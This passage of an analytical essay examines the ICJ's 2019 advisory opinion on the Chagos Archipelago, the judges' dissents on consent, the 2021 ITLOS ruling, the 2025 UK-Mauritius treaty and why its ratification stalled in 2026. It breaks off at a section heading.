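Britain also argued that the 2015 arbitral award had already largely determined the consequences the Assembly was asking about. The arbitrators had held that Britain's 1965 promise to return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence was legally binding. Webb, who discloses in her article that she was counsel for Britain, also objects on grounds of fairness that an advisory proceeding lacks the full written exchange and the right of reply at the hearing that a state gets in a contentious case.

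Britain also argued the substance in case the court decided to answer. It said that Mauritius's elected ministers had agreed to the separation in 1965, in return for up to £3 million and other undertakings, and that Mauritius had reaffirmed its agreement after independence. It also said that customary law at that time did not forbid a colonial power to detach part of a colony. Britain did not defend the removal of the Chagossians, which its Solicitor General called "shameful and wrong".

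### The reply and the dissents

All 14 judges agreed that the Court had jurisdiction, and 12 of them voted to answer. Their reasoning on consent is short. They wrote that the Assembly wanted help with its own work on decolonisation, in which it had a long record, and had not asked them to resolve a territorial dispute. The issues were inseparable from that work. The judges might have to decide points of law on which Britain and Mauritius disagreed, but this did not mean that they were dealing with a bilateral dispute. They dealt with the 2015 award just as briefly, saying that the arbitrators had decided different issues and that, in any case, an opinion goes to the Assembly and not to states.

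The majority said very little about Mauritius's earlier attempts to sue. The fullest answer to Britain comes from Xue Hanqin, then the Court's vice-president, in a declaration reprinted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2019). Xue started from 1965, when British officials knew they were creating a new colony and doubted they could escape criticism at the UN. The Assembly passed a resolution about the colony 38 days after Britain created it. On Xue's account, the controversy was in the Assembly from the start, as the Western Sahara test requires, and Mauritius's later attempts in other courts did not change its nature.

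Xue added that anyone who calls this an ordinary territorial dispute between Britain and Mauritius has to assume that decolonisation finished in 1968 with the islands in British hands. Whether it had finished was what the Assembly wanted to know. The argument is clever, but it also applies to the opposing view, since anyone who calls the matter solely one of decolonisation has to assume that decolonisation did not finish.

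Donoghue, the American judge, thought her colleagues had plainly decided "the very issues that Mauritius has sought to adjudicate" when they advised that Britain must end its administration. Mauritius itself had told the Court in its written comments that a ruling on decolonisation would fully dispose of the sovereignty question.

She also explained why the 1975 precedent did not help them. The answer on Western Sahara did not affect Spain's current rights, while the answer on Chagos declared Britain's present conduct wrongful. Any dispute that the Assembly votes to send to the Court will have a broader frame of reference, since the Assembly would not otherwise send it. If having such a frame is enough, she wrote, the Court's promise to decline requests that evade consent is "hollow".

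Donoghue would still have advised the Assembly on whether colonial peoples had a right to self-determination under customary law between 1965 and 1968, what the right contained, and what it required of colonial powers. The Court would have left others to apply that answer to Britain.

Peter Tomka, the Slovak judge, cast the other vote against answering. In *Declaration of Judge Tomka*, Tomka (2019) objected mainly to how the question had reached the Court. The African states had submitted Mauritius's own draft unchanged. The islands had not been on the agenda of the Assembly or its decolonisation committee from 1969 until the request, so he doubted that the Court was assisting any work under way. He had wanted to decline Serbia's question on Kosovo for the same reason, and he noted that the Assembly had acknowledged that opinion and done nothing further with it.

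Tomka thought the Court should have stayed out, but once his colleagues had outvoted him, he agreed with them that the decolonisation of Mauritius was incomplete and that Britain had to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago. The votes on the substance were therefore 13 to one.

*Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* (Gevorgian, 2019) takes a position between the two camps. The Russian judge voted to answer, but he thought that this request, more than any before it, was on the borderline between advice and a lawsuit. He thought the majority crossed that line in a single paragraph, by calling Britain's administration a wrongful act for which Britain bears international responsibility. In the Namibia and wall proceedings the Court could rely on earlier findings by the Security Council, but here it had none. Tomka made a similar complaint and pointed to the French text of the request, which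 asks whether decolonisation was "validement" completed, a question about legal validity rather than wrongdoing. As Webb points out, the finding appears only in the majority's reasoning and not in their formal answer to the Assembly.

### Which side has the better argument

The objectors are more convincing on whether Chagos was a dispute between two states. The majority wrote as though a matter of concern to the UN could not also be a bilateral dispute, but Chagos was plainly both.

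In *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius*, a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, Amann (2019) thinks the objection is weak because far more than two states have a stake. Some of the Chagossians live in Seychelles, the whole Indian Ocean region has an interest in how others use the islands, and Britain says the base protects people around the world. All of this is true, but outsiders have a stake in most serious disputes, and the Court does not normally accept an outside stake as a substitute for consent.

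In *Placing Sovereignty*, Danchin asks whether Donoghue was at least partly right and recalls a 1995 case that supports her. Portugal had sued Australia over a treaty Australia had made with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. Both Portugal and Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The judges agreed that self-determination creates an obligation erga omnes, a duty that each state owes to all the others. But they refused to decide the case because they would have had to rule on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. So at least in contentious cases, the Court needs the consent of a state accused of breaking a rule, even when every state has an interest in that rule.

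The reply that an opinion settles nothing is better and formally correct, but it is incomplete. DIPublico points out that a judgment in a contentious case does not bind outsiders either, yet the Court will not decide a case whose very subject matter is the legal interests of an absent state. The Court laid down that rule in 1954, in Italy's case against France, Britain and the United States, because it would have had to rule on Albania's responsibility. If consent protected states only from binding decisions, Albania's absence would not have mattered.

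An advisory opinion can also have large practical effects. In 2021 a law of the sea tribunal treated the Chagos opinion as having in effect resolved sovereignty in Mauritius's favour. Such effects help the sponsors of a request but undermine their argument to the Court that an opinion binds nobody, especially when they later argue that the state concerned must comply. The JURIST commentary *Chagos Archipelago Deal* (2024) attacks this combination as a "work-around", in which the Court pretends that a contentious case is a request for advice and others then claim that the advice is binding.

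The best reply is that every UN member has accepted the Charter, including the article that lets the General Assembly ask the Court any legal question. The Court gave this reply to Spain in 1975 but left it out of its answer on consent in 2019. The great powers have the weakest grounds to complain, since they ratified a Charter that gave them a veto in the Security Council but none in the Assembly. They have therefore agreed that the Court may state how the law applies to their conduct, though not that it may bind them, and an advisory opinion is not binding.

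Donoghue would answer that states agreed to a procedure for advising the UN, not to a "fall-back mechanism" for governments that cannot sue. But the Charter's phrase "any legal question" does not exclude questions in dispute between states, and excluding them would prevent the Assembly from asking most of the important ones.

On balance, the reply is stronger than the objection, although the majority relied on the weaker part of the reply. The majority would have been more candid if it had said that Chagos was both a bilateral dispute and a UN matter, that an opinion might damage Britain's position, and that Britain had accepted this risk when it joined the UN.

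A sponsor should expect the objection to be raised in The Hague and to fail there. A simple precaution against Tomka's complaint is to have the Assembly debate the subject and pass resolutions on it for some time before asking for an opinion. The objection carries more weight outside the courtroom. It gave Canada and others a principled reason to withhold their votes, and it gives the losing state a respectable reason to disregard the result. More than five years after the opinion, the commentary in JURIST quoted Donoghue's dissent to argue that international law did not require Britain to hand over the islands.

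### Whether the judges know enough

A state can also object that the judges lack the evidence to answer. Under the Western Sahara opinion, the Court needs "sufficient information and evidence" to reach a judicial conclusion on any disputed fact that its answer depends on.

Britain raised this objection over Chagos as well. According to the hearing transcript published by the ICJ (2018), Britain's Solicitor General said that the facts about the 1965 agreement were complex and vigorously contested, and that the Court could determine them only in a contentious case. The judges replied that they had abundant material. Thirty-one states and the African Union had filed written statements, the UN had sent a large dossier, and the participants had produced official records from the 1960s.

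Some of the most damaging evidence came from Britain's own files. On 22 September 1965 the prime minister's private secretary briefed him before he met Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, the premier of Mauritius. "The object is to frighten him with hope," he wrote. Ramgoolam was to hope for independence and fear that it might not come unless he was "sensible" about the islands. Ramgoolam, who had asked for a lease instead, accepted detachment in principle the next day. The judges concluded that this agreement did not express the free and genuine will of the people. Even Donoghue did not think disputed facts were a reason to decline.

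The objection was stronger in 2004. Israel said it needed the wall to stop deadly attacks, and whether self-defence or military necessity could justify a particular stretch depended on facts Israel knew best. But Israel used its written statement mainly to argue that the Court should not answer. Thomas Buergenthal, then the American judge, cast the only vote against answering. In a passage quoted in IJL's *JUSTICE* (2025), the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, he wrote that the Court did not have "the requisite factual bases for its sweeping findings". He added that Israel had no duty to take part, so the judges could not hold its silence against it. His colleagues thought UN reports and other material before them were enough.

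In 2024 Julia Sebutinde, then the Court's vice-president, cast the only vote against answering the question on Israel's occupation. She wrote that the judges lacked balanced and reliable information about the conflict, and that an opinion would interfere with the framework for negotiations that Israel and the Palestinians had agreed. The majority cited the UN's dossier and statements from more than fifty states and organisations.

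The Jewish lawyers' association had sent the Court its own submission for that proceeding. It relied on Buergenthal about the facts and, as a further extract in IJL shows, on Donoghue about consent. The Court does not add such submissions to the case file, but participating governments may cite them.

If a state could stop an opinion by refusing to take part and withholding its evidence, it would regain the power to block that the advisory procedure denies it. The judges have good reason not to allow this, but they will still lack the facts the state withholds. When the answer depends on what a government knew and feared at the time, an opinion written without its help will rest more on inference, and the government will find it easier to reject.

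### Too abstract or too political

The nuclear-armed states and their allies made nearly the opposite complaint in the proceeding that ended in 1996. The Assembly's question about nuclear weapons named no state and no dispute, and they called it vague, abstract and political. The judges relied on the Court's 1948 statement that it may give an opinion on any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". They did not think they had to imagine particular scenarios before stating the rules, and they refused to inquire into the political motives behind the request. Some governments warned that an opinion would damage disarmament talks, while others expected it to help. The judges did not consider such predictions a compelling reason to decline.

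The Assembly also did not have to explain why it wanted the opinion. The judges said that it "has the right to decide for itself on the usefulness of an opinion". The Court quoted this passage again in 2019, and it answers much of Tomka's complaint that the Assembly had long neglected the Chagos Islands. But it also removes most of what was left of the Court's discretion. As DIPublico had predicted, if the Assembly alone judges whether it needs advice, its request will probably decide the matter.

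A sponsor cannot draft a question that avoids both kinds of complaint. A question that closely describes one state's conduct resembles a lawsuit, and making it more general makes it look more academic. Spain made both complaints in the 1975 proceeding on Western Sahara, arguing that the questions raised the issue of sovereignty over the territory and that they served no useful purpose. The judges answered the questions anyway, and they have answered every request from the Assembly since.

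## Britain and the Chagos Islands from the 2019 opinion to the 2025 treaty

When the Court gave its opinion on the Chagos Islands in February 2019, nobody could make Britain act on it. Britain held the islands and could veto action by the Security Council, and its closest ally had a base there. Britain rejected the opinion at once, but in 2025 it signed a treaty recognising Mauritius as the sovereign. Between the opinion and the treaty, a series of votes and rulings, most of them minor on their own, made the British position steadily harder to maintain.

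### Detachment, removal and the base

The Chagos Archipelago lies in the Indian Ocean, about 2,200 kilometres from Mauritius and 9,600 from Britain. Its largest island, Diego Garcia, covers 27 square kilometres. Britain governed the islands from 1814 as a dependency of its colony of Mauritius.

In February 1964 American officials told Britain that they wanted a military communications facility on Diego Garcia. According to the ICJ's summary of its opinion, British officials were then to recommend that their government acquire the land, resettle the population and pay compensation, while the United States would pay to build and maintain the facility. On 8 November 1965 Britain detached the Chagos Islands from Mauritius and put them into a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory. Mauritius became independent without them in March 1968.

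A 1966 agreement made the territory available for British and American defence for 50 years, and it was extended in 2016 for another 20. A minute agreed on the same day in 1966 listed the "administrative measures" Britain would take, including "resettling any inhabitants".

Britain emptied the islands between 1967 and 1973 by stopping islanders who had gone abroad from coming home and removing the others by force. The main removal from Diego Garcia took place in July and September 1971, a few months after an ordinance made it unlawful to be in the archipelago without a permit. The Chagossians and their descendants now live mostly in Mauritius, Seychelles and Britain.

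### What the Court decided and what it left out

On 25 February 2019 the judges advised, by thirteen votes to one, that the decolonisation of Mauritius "was not lawfully completed" in 1968. They advised by the same margin that Britain must end its administration of the islands "as rapidly as possible", and that all UN members must co-operate with the UN to complete the decolonisation.

The result depended on the law as it stood between 1965 and 1968. The judges rejected Britain's reading of that law and held that peoples already had a customary right to self-determination, which the Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence had stated. The right covered the whole of a colony's territory, so the colonial power could detach a part only if the people freely and genuinely agreed. No participant had shown the judges a case after 1960 in which the UN accepted a detachment meant to keep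 the land under colonial rule. The 1965 agreement was not free and genuine, since the ministers who gave it were running a colony under British authority.

In its short formal answers, the Court set no date for Britain's departure and did not mention the base. Its finding that Britain's administration is a continuing wrongful act appears only in the reasoning. Most importantly, the Court did not say in the answers which state is sovereign. Judge Iwasawa, who voted with the majority, observed in a declaration quoted by Webb that the Court had not determined the islands' eventual legal status. The Court left it to the General Assembly to decide how to complete the decolonisation and to address the islanders' return, which the Court described as a human rights issue.

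Some of this restraint was unavoidable. The judges had justified giving an opinion by saying that the Assembly had not asked them to settle a territorial dispute, so they could hardly award the territory to one side. But this left Mauritius without the ruling it most wanted, that the islands belonged to it. It spent the next two years getting other bodies to recognise its sovereignty.

### Britain's refusal and the missed deadline

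The day after the opinion, an opposition member of Parliament asked whether the government would hand the islands back. The Foreign Office minister Alan Duncan replied that she was "labouring under a serious misapprehension", because the Court had given an advisory opinion, not a judgment. He called the request for the opinion a misuse of the General Assembly's powers. The government's formal response two months later repeated the argument and added that the base helped keep people safe in Britain and around the world.

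Mauritius returned to the Assembly and, on 22 May 2019, won a follow-up resolution (73/295) by 116 votes to six, with 56 abstentions. Britain, the United States, Australia, Hungary, Israel and the Maldives voted against. The Assembly had requested the opinion in 2017 by 94 votes to 15, so the Court's answer had evidently increased support for Mauritius and reduced support for Britain.

The Assembly filled two of the gaps by demanding that Britain withdraw unconditionally within six months and by affirming that the islands form "an integral part of the territory of Mauritius". The Court had said this only of their status in 1965. The Assembly also called on the UN's specialised agencies to recognise the islands as Mauritian, a request that later proved more useful than the deadline.

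Britain's ambassador, Karen Pierce, said before the vote that her government was "not in doubt" about its sovereignty over the islands. She complained that the resolution went beyond the opinion by setting a deadline. It did, but the Court had expressly left such matters to the Assembly. She also said that Britain was not challenging the authority of the Assembly or the Court.

The six-month deadline passed on 22 November 2019 without acknowledgement from Britain. Pravind Jugnauth, the prime minister of Mauritius, accused Britain of "blatant disregard" for the opinion and the resolution. Webb recounts that when the UN Secretary-General invited every member to report on how it was carrying out the resolution, only seven replied, including Britain, the United States and Australia, which had voted against it. Britain told the Secretary-General that it did not "share the Court's approach" and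 that the judges had paid too little attention to important facts.

Fifteen months after the opinion, Britain had changed nothing on the islands. If nothing had changed after that, the opinion would have looked like little more than a moral victory.

### Stamps, tuna and nuclear monitors

The change came through organisations that had to decide, in their routine work, which country the islands belonged to. The British government later described this process in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, which it laid before Parliament with the 2025 treaty. The memorandum says that the opinion and the resolution are not legally binding but had "meaningful real-world impact" on whether British sovereignty could last.

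In 2021 the congress of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, recognised Mauritius as the state responsible for the islands' international post. The Union then barred British Indian Ocean Territory stamps from international mail. This was a minor inconvenience, since the territory's only residents are connected to a military base, but officials worried that a UN body had been able to restrict what Britain did there on the basis of the opinion and the resolution.

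Other members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, which manages tuna fishing in the region, also routinely challenged Britain's status there. Britain had procedural difficulties at the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, which has equipment on Diego Garcia. None of this threatened the base, but officials now had to defend British sovereignty in technical meetings where it had once been taken for granted.

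The government wrote the memorandum to justify its own treaty, so it had reason to make the pressure sound strong. But the individual events are clear enough, and the government concedes in the memorandum that the stamp decision had limited immediate effect.

### How a tribunal made the opinion count

A lawsuit between Mauritius and the Maldives was by far the most important of these events, although the two states had no dispute over the islands themselves. On 18 June 2019, less than a month after the Assembly's resolution, Mauritius began proceedings to fix its sea boundary with the Maldives, about 500 kilometres from the archipelago, and so settle each state's rights to the fish and seabed. Both states are parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for such suits. In September they agreed to move the case to a special chamber of nine judges at the International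 Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

The Maldives raised five preliminary objections, two of which looked strong enough to end the case. One was that Mauritius had a boundary with the Maldives only if it owned the Chagos Islands, so the chamber would first have to decide who owned them. The tribunal can decide only disputes about the Convention, which does not cover sovereignty over land. The other was that deciding the question in Britain's absence would break the rule protecting absent states, which the Court had laid down in the 1954 case about Albania.

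The chamber accepted both rules but rejected both objections on 28 January 2021. In ITLOS's *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary Between Mauritius and Maldives* (2021), the judges first reduced the two objections to a single question, whether a dispute over sovereignty still existed. If it did, the case could not proceed. If it had been resolved in favour of Mauritius, Britain had no rights at stake and the chamber only had to draw the boundary.

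The judges agreed that the opinion was not binding, but they distinguished binding force from authority. They wrote that the Court's findings in an advisory opinion "carry no less weight and authority than those in judgments" because the Court reaches them with the same rigour. No tribunal could therefore disregard those findings just because they came in an advisory opinion.

The chamber then considered what the Court's findings implied. The Court had not named a sovereign, but it had found that the detachment was unlawful and that Britain's continued administration was a wrongful act. In the chamber's view, a British claim to own the islands contradicted both findings. The Court had also written that Britain must respect the territorial integrity of Mauritius, "including the Chagos Archipelago", and the chamber read this as suggesting that the islands were Mauritian. It concluded that Mauritian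 sovereignty "can be inferred" from the opinion. It relied heavily on the finding of a wrongful act, which the Court had kept out of its formal answers.

The chamber used the Assembly's resolution as support, giving it more weight than an ordinary recommendation because the Court had left it to the Assembly to say how Mauritius's decolonisation should be completed. The chamber held that Britain's failure to meet the deadline further weakened its claim.

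Britain still claimed the islands, and the Maldives argued that this alone proved there was a dispute. The chamber replied that a "mere assertion" does not prove a dispute exists. It found it "inconceivable" that a state obliged to leave as rapidly as possible could have a legal interest in fixing the islands' permanent sea boundary. It therefore held that Britain was not a necessary party and that the case could go on with Mauritius treated as the coastal state.

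In an earlier law of the sea arbitration against Russia, Ukraine had General Assembly resolutions supporting its claim to Crimea but no court ruling on who owned the peninsula, and the arbitrators would not treat the question as settled. The Maldives relied on that award against Mauritius. The chamber distinguished it because Mauritius had the Court's advisory opinion as well as an Assembly majority, and it ruled for Mauritius.

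### Was the chamber right?

The Maldives' lawyers had already made the best argument against this reasoning. The Court had agreed to give its 2019 opinion because, it said, it was not resolving a dispute between Britain and Mauritius. The chamber itself wrote that no court may resolve such a dispute without both states' consent, whether in a lawsuit or in advisory proceedings. The dispute was therefore still open in 2021, unless the opinion had resolved it, in which case the Court had evaded the need for Britain's consent. The chamber replied that an opinion can have implications for a dispute without resolving it, but then treated those implications as if they had settled the dispute.

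The Maldives also pointed out that a state obliged to hand over territory has not necessarily lost it already. Colonial powers have often remained the lawful sovereign of a place they were obliged to decolonise until they did so. The chamber answered that in the case of Mauritius the two issues were "inseparably related". That may be so, but the chamber gave little argument for it. The Maldives noted that in 2018 Mauritius had asked the Court to say that Britain must let Mauritius settle its boundary with the Maldives, and that the Court had not said so.

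Mauritius replied that both sides had agreed during the advisory proceeding that an answer about decolonisation would inevitably settle sovereignty as well. Britain had made this argument to persuade the judges not to answer. They answered anyway, knowing what both sides expected, which made it hard for Britain to maintain afterwards that the opinion had left sovereignty undecided.

Britain's claim was also weak on its merits. Monaghan's *Reflections on the UK's Assertion of Sovereignty over the Chagos Archipelago* calls it "tenuous" because it rests on an agreement that Britain obtained from its own colony. But the rule about absent states protects states with weak claims too, because it exists so that a court does not have to judge a claim without hearing from the state that makes it.

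The critics have the stronger logical argument, but the chamber had the stronger practical one, because it could have kept the British claim alive only by giving a government's repeated denials more weight than the view of thirteen judges. Still, the judgment supports Donoghue's dissent, because the chamber read the opinion much as she had. Neither court could have ruled directly against Britain on sovereignty, since the Court lacked Britain's consent to a lawsuit and the chamber lacked jurisdiction over land, but the opinion and the judgment together came close to such a ruling.

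The final ruling came in April 2023. According to Fietta's *ITLOS delimits maritime boundary in Mauritius v. Maldives*, a law firm's note on the decision, the chamber drew a single line between the two states' waters and seabed within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. It rejected Mauritius's claim to seabed further out because Mauritius had not shown that its land extended naturally that far under the sea. It also refused to let Mauritius measure from a reef visible only at low tide. Times of Addu's *Maldives-Mauritius boundary issue* (2023), a Maldivian report, treated the outcome as a win for the Maldives. The Maldives did largely win on the seabed, but the binding judgment also drew a Mauritian boundary around islands Britain still governed.

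### Why a judgment against someone else mattered to Britain

Britain was not a party, so the judgments did not bind it. In November 2019 the minister Christopher Pincher had told Parliament that the case "can have no effect for the UK". By 2025 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office listed the 2021 judgment first among the opinion's practical effects. Officials wrote that the judgment had "confirmed the risk" that somebody could successfully bring a binding case against Britain in the same forum.

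Britain had agreed to be sued under the law of the sea convention when it joined. Its successful defence in the 2015 arbitration was that the dispute over sovereignty lay outside the arbitrators' jurisdiction. A later tribunal that followed the 2021 chamber would treat that dispute as settled. Britain would then lose this defence and face a binding judgment, based on consent it had given years earlier for other purposes.

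This is perhaps the most valuable thing the advisory opinion did for Mauritius. It could remove an obstacle that had made Britain's existing consent useless, though it could not create consent where Britain had given none. A great power that has accepted few treaties with compulsory dispute settlement would have much less to fear from such an opinion. The United States, for example, has never joined the law of the sea convention.

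Later tribunals would not have had to follow the chamber, and lawyers can disagree about how likely they were to do so. The main argument about the treaty in Britain came to be over how real the danger was and whether it was the government's true motive.

### From dissuasion to negotiation

Throughout 2021 and 2022, Britain tried to persuade Mauritius to drop its legal campaign. Mauritius kept saying in public that it would continue until it had a binding judgment. By the middle of 2022, according to the Foreign Office memorandum, officials had concluded that only negotiations would stop the campaign.

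They worried more about running the base than about sovereignty. According to the memorandum, a binding judgment could have affected secure communications and permission for aircraft to fly over neighbouring countries. It could also have made contractors harder to find and more expensive, and investment in the base would have fallen. In *The Status of the Chagos Archipelago*, written for the Law Library of Congress, Feikert-Ahalt reports a warning from Keir Starmer, the prime minister who signed the treaty, that even if Britain ignored a judgment, "international organisations and other countries would act on them". Something similar had already happened on a small scale with the stamps.

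On 3 November 2022, a Conservative government announced talks on "the exercise of sovereignty" over the islands. Three and a half years earlier, Britain had told the Assembly that it had no doubts about its sovereignty. The Conservatives held eleven rounds of talks before losing office in July 2024. The Labour government that replaced them says it inherited a nearly final treaty. After two more rounds, Britain and Mauritius announced a political agreement on 3 October 2024.

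Feikert-Ahalt reports that the British foreign secretary said the United States disliked the uncertainty and had "strongly encouraged" Britain to reach a deal. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Britain sent the final text to the new administration and waited for it to confirm its approval in writing. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, then said publicly that the agreement secured the base for the long term. So although the Court had not needed any great power's consent to give its opinion, Britain did not want to act on the opinion without American approval.

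Starmer and Navin Ramgoolam, the prime minister of Mauritius, signed the treaty on 22 May 2025. Ramgoolam's father, then premier, had accepted the detachment in 1965. The treaty can take effect only after both countries complete their domestic procedures, and it later stalled in Britain.

### What the two governments agreed

Article 1 of the treaty reads in full: "Mauritius is sovereign over the Chagos Archipelago in its entirety, including Diego Garcia." Neither the Court nor the tribunal in Hamburg had stated this so directly. The preamble refers to the decisions of international courts, naming the ICJ, and to the need to complete the decolonisation of Mauritius.

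Mauritius in turn authorises Britain to exercise Mauritian rights over Diego Garcia for 99 years. The two countries can extend this by 40 years if they agree on terms. If they do not, Britain has the right for another 40 years to accept any terms Mauritius offers someone else.

Britain would keep everything it needs to run the base, including control over armed operations, weapons storage, communications and access to the island. It would have to tell Mauritius promptly about any armed attack on another state launched directly from the base, but it would not need permission. Mauritius would get the right to issue stamps and coins for Diego Garcia and to register the births and deaths of its own citizens there. It would also own the fish and other natural resources, but would need British agreement to exercise its rights over those around Diego Garcia.

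The security terms become looser with distance from the base:

| Area | What applies |
|---|---|
| Diego Garcia and 12 nautical miles around it | Britain has full responsibility for defence and security |
| Between 12 and 24 nautical miles | Both governments must agree before anyone builds or places a structure or sensor at sea |
| Sea beyond 24 nautical miles, and the other islands | Mauritius must carry out a security review before allowing structures at sea or development on land |
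| The whole archipelago outside Diego Garcia | Both must agree to the presence of any other country's security forces, except in some emergencies |

If Britain and Mauritius still disagree after a security review, a project can go ahead only if a joint commission approves it, which requires both countries to agree. Feikert-Ahalt reports that this gives Britain an "effective veto" over development near the base on Diego Garcia.

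Britain would pay Mauritius £165 million a year for three years and £120 million a year after that, with increases for inflation from the fourteenth year. It would also pay £45 million a year for 25 years for development projects, and a single £40 million into a trust fund for Chagossians. Two totals are in use, both correct, and people tend to quote the one that supports their argument. The government puts the total at £3.4 billion, a "net present value", which counts money due in the distant future as worth much less than money due now. The government also gives an average of £101 million a year in 2025 prices, which comes to about £10 billion over 99 years.

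Britain also used the treaty to end more than a decade of litigation before several tribunals and to prevent any more without its consent. The treaty is the "full and final settlement" of every Mauritian claim about the islands. Disagreements over what it means go to the joint commission and then to negotiation between the two governments, not to a court. Mauritius can terminate the treaty only if Britain fails to pay, if Britain attacks or threatens to attack Mauritius, or if an attack on Mauritius comes from the base. If Britain disputes the grounds for termination, it can take the matter to arbitration.

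In 2025 Britain and the United States accepted a treaty that resembles in substance the lease the elder Ramgoolam asked for in September 1965. The British minister told him at the time that the United States would not accept a lease.

### The islanders

The treaty is between two governments, like most earlier settlements of the islanders' affairs. In 1972 Mauritius accepted £650,000 from Britain for the cost of resettling them. In 1982 it accepted £4 million to settle their claims and promised to get a signed renunciation from each islander living in Mauritius. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected an application against Britain by 1,786 Chagossians, mainly because the 1982 agreement had settled their claims.

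The islanders' own demands are clearest in their lawsuits. Louis Olivier Bancoult, who was born in the archipelago, persuaded an English court in 2000 to strike down the ban on living there. The government let Chagossians return to all the islands except Diego Garcia, then withdrew that right in 2004, and the House of Lords upheld the withdrawal in 2008. In November 2016 the government again decided against resettlement, citing feasibility, defence and cost, and offered about £40 million to support Chagossians where they now lived. Bancoult and Solange Hoareau, an islander from Seychelles, challenged that decision too.

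Under the advisory procedure, Chagossians could speak only through a government. One of them, Liseby Elysé, gave a statement at the 2018 hearing, and Britain's Solicitor General called her statement very moving. But on resettlement, the General Assembly's question to the Court mentioned only Mauritius's "nationals, in particular those of Chagossian origin". Britain pointed out that there were also large Chagossian communities in Britain and Seychelles. The Court repeated the Assembly's wording and left the issue of resettlement to the Assembly.

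The law of self-determination also made it harder for the islanders to have a separate say. On the Court's reasoning, the right to choose freely belonged to the people of the whole colony of Mauritius, who were entitled to an undivided territory. The Court did not consider whether the small number who had lived on the detached part might want something different from the majority. Webb quotes the legal scholar Stephen Allen, who found this consistent with the "statist character" of international law. Allen was still disappointed that the Court gave so little guidance on the islanders' rights, since their suffering had been so prominent in the arguments.

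On the day the Assembly's deadline for Britain had passed, a UK Chagos Support Association post described Chagossians as "still waiting for justice". In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against Bancoult and Hoareau, who had relied on the opinion and the Assembly's resolution to argue that European human rights law applied on the islands. The judges said that the opinion was about completing the decolonisation of Mauritius and had not decided the question of resettlement. Six months later, Mauritius won its case in Hamburg on the basis of the same opinion.

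The treaty makes some provision for the Chagossians but gives them no right to return. Its preamble recognises "the wrongs of the past". Mauritius is "free to" resettle people on the islands other than Diego Garcia but has no duty to do so, and Mauritian law would set the terms of any return. Mauritius would also set up the trust fund for Chagossians. Those who live in Britain or Seychelles would therefore depend on the decisions of a government they may never have voted for.

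A group of UN human rights experts criticised the agreement on related grounds soon after the signing. In a statement quoted by Feikert-Ahalt, they wrote that it "appears to be at variance with the Chagossians' right to return", because it keeps them off Diego Garcia and away from their ancestral land. Britain would control access to the island for another 99 years, so someone removed from it in 1971 would still need British permission to go back.

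## Why the Chagos treaty stalled, and how much the opinion achieved

Britain signed a treaty in May 2025 to transfer sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to Mauritius. By late November 2026 it had not ratified the treaty, so the treaty was not in force and Britain still administered the islands. The legislation Britain needed was close to passing when President Trump turned against the deal, and Britain would not go ahead without his support.

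### How the bill ran out of time

The government introduced the necessary bill in Parliament on 15 July 2025. On 9 September the House of Commons backed it in principle by 330 votes to 179, according to *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2025), a note by the Labour MP Valerie Vaz. The Mauritian newspaper Le Mauricien gives the later dates in *Chagos : échéance initiale confirmée au mois prochain* (2026). The bill left the Commons on 20 October, and the Lords passed an amended version on 12 January 2026. On 20 January the Commons accepted one of the Lords' amendments, rejected the others and sent the bill back.

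Trump attacked the deal that same day. He was angry with foreign leaders who had criticised his wish to take over Greenland, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). On social media he called the transfer of the islands "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" and another reason for the United States to acquire Greenland. His administration had welcomed the treaty eight months earlier.

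Shortly before the Lords were to debate the bill again on 26 January, Conservative peers tabled an amendment asserting that ratification would breach the 1966 agreement that made the islands available for British and American defence. The government took the bill off the Lords' agenda, and it went no further.

### Did the United States have a legal right to object?

The 1966 agreement begins by stating that the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty". In *Why the UK should not cede the Chagos Islands to Mauritius*, a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, the Oxford law professor Ekins (2026) takes this to mean that Britain needs American consent to give the islands up. Ekins adds that ratifying the new treaty without that consent would also breach the treaty itself, because Britain and Mauritius each confirm in it that the treaty does not conflict with any of its obligations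 to other states.

Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues instead that the sentence reassured Britain that it would keep sovereignty despite the broad rights it was giving the Americans, and did not promise them that the islands would always be British. It adds that an agreement with an expiry date could hardly contain such a promise. Chatham House also argues that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave up any American right to object when he publicly endorsed the deal in May 2025, because a foreign minister's statements bind the state. Ekins replies that Rubio's welcome was not consent, since the two governments had not finished negotiating changes to the 1966 agreement.

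Chatham House argues convincingly that Britain made no permanent promise. But the 1966 agreement runs until 2036, and a transfer before then is hard to reconcile with its opening sentence. The dispute had little practical importance, because ministers had already accepted that they needed a new understanding with Washington. In the January debate recorded in Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty listed an update of the agreement among the steps Britain had to complete before ratifying. When an MP asked him when he had first learned that the United States could effectively veto the treaty, he said he did not understand the premise of the question.

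Doughty answered on 13 April, telling the Commons that Britain "could not let the treaty enter into force without US support" (Hansard, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*, 2026). British and American officials had finished the text of the updated agreement, which needed only political approval and signature. But Trump's position appeared to have changed "in recent weeks", so the two governments could not complete it. The bill therefore could not pass before the parliamentary session ended, and it was too far advanced to carry over into the next, so it lapsed in May.

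Doughty insisted the government had not abandoned the treaty. In June the attorney general, Lord Hermer, was still telling a parliamentary committee that Britain meant to ratify within weeks, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : Londres veut ratifier le traité avec Maurice*.

### Why Trump changed his mind

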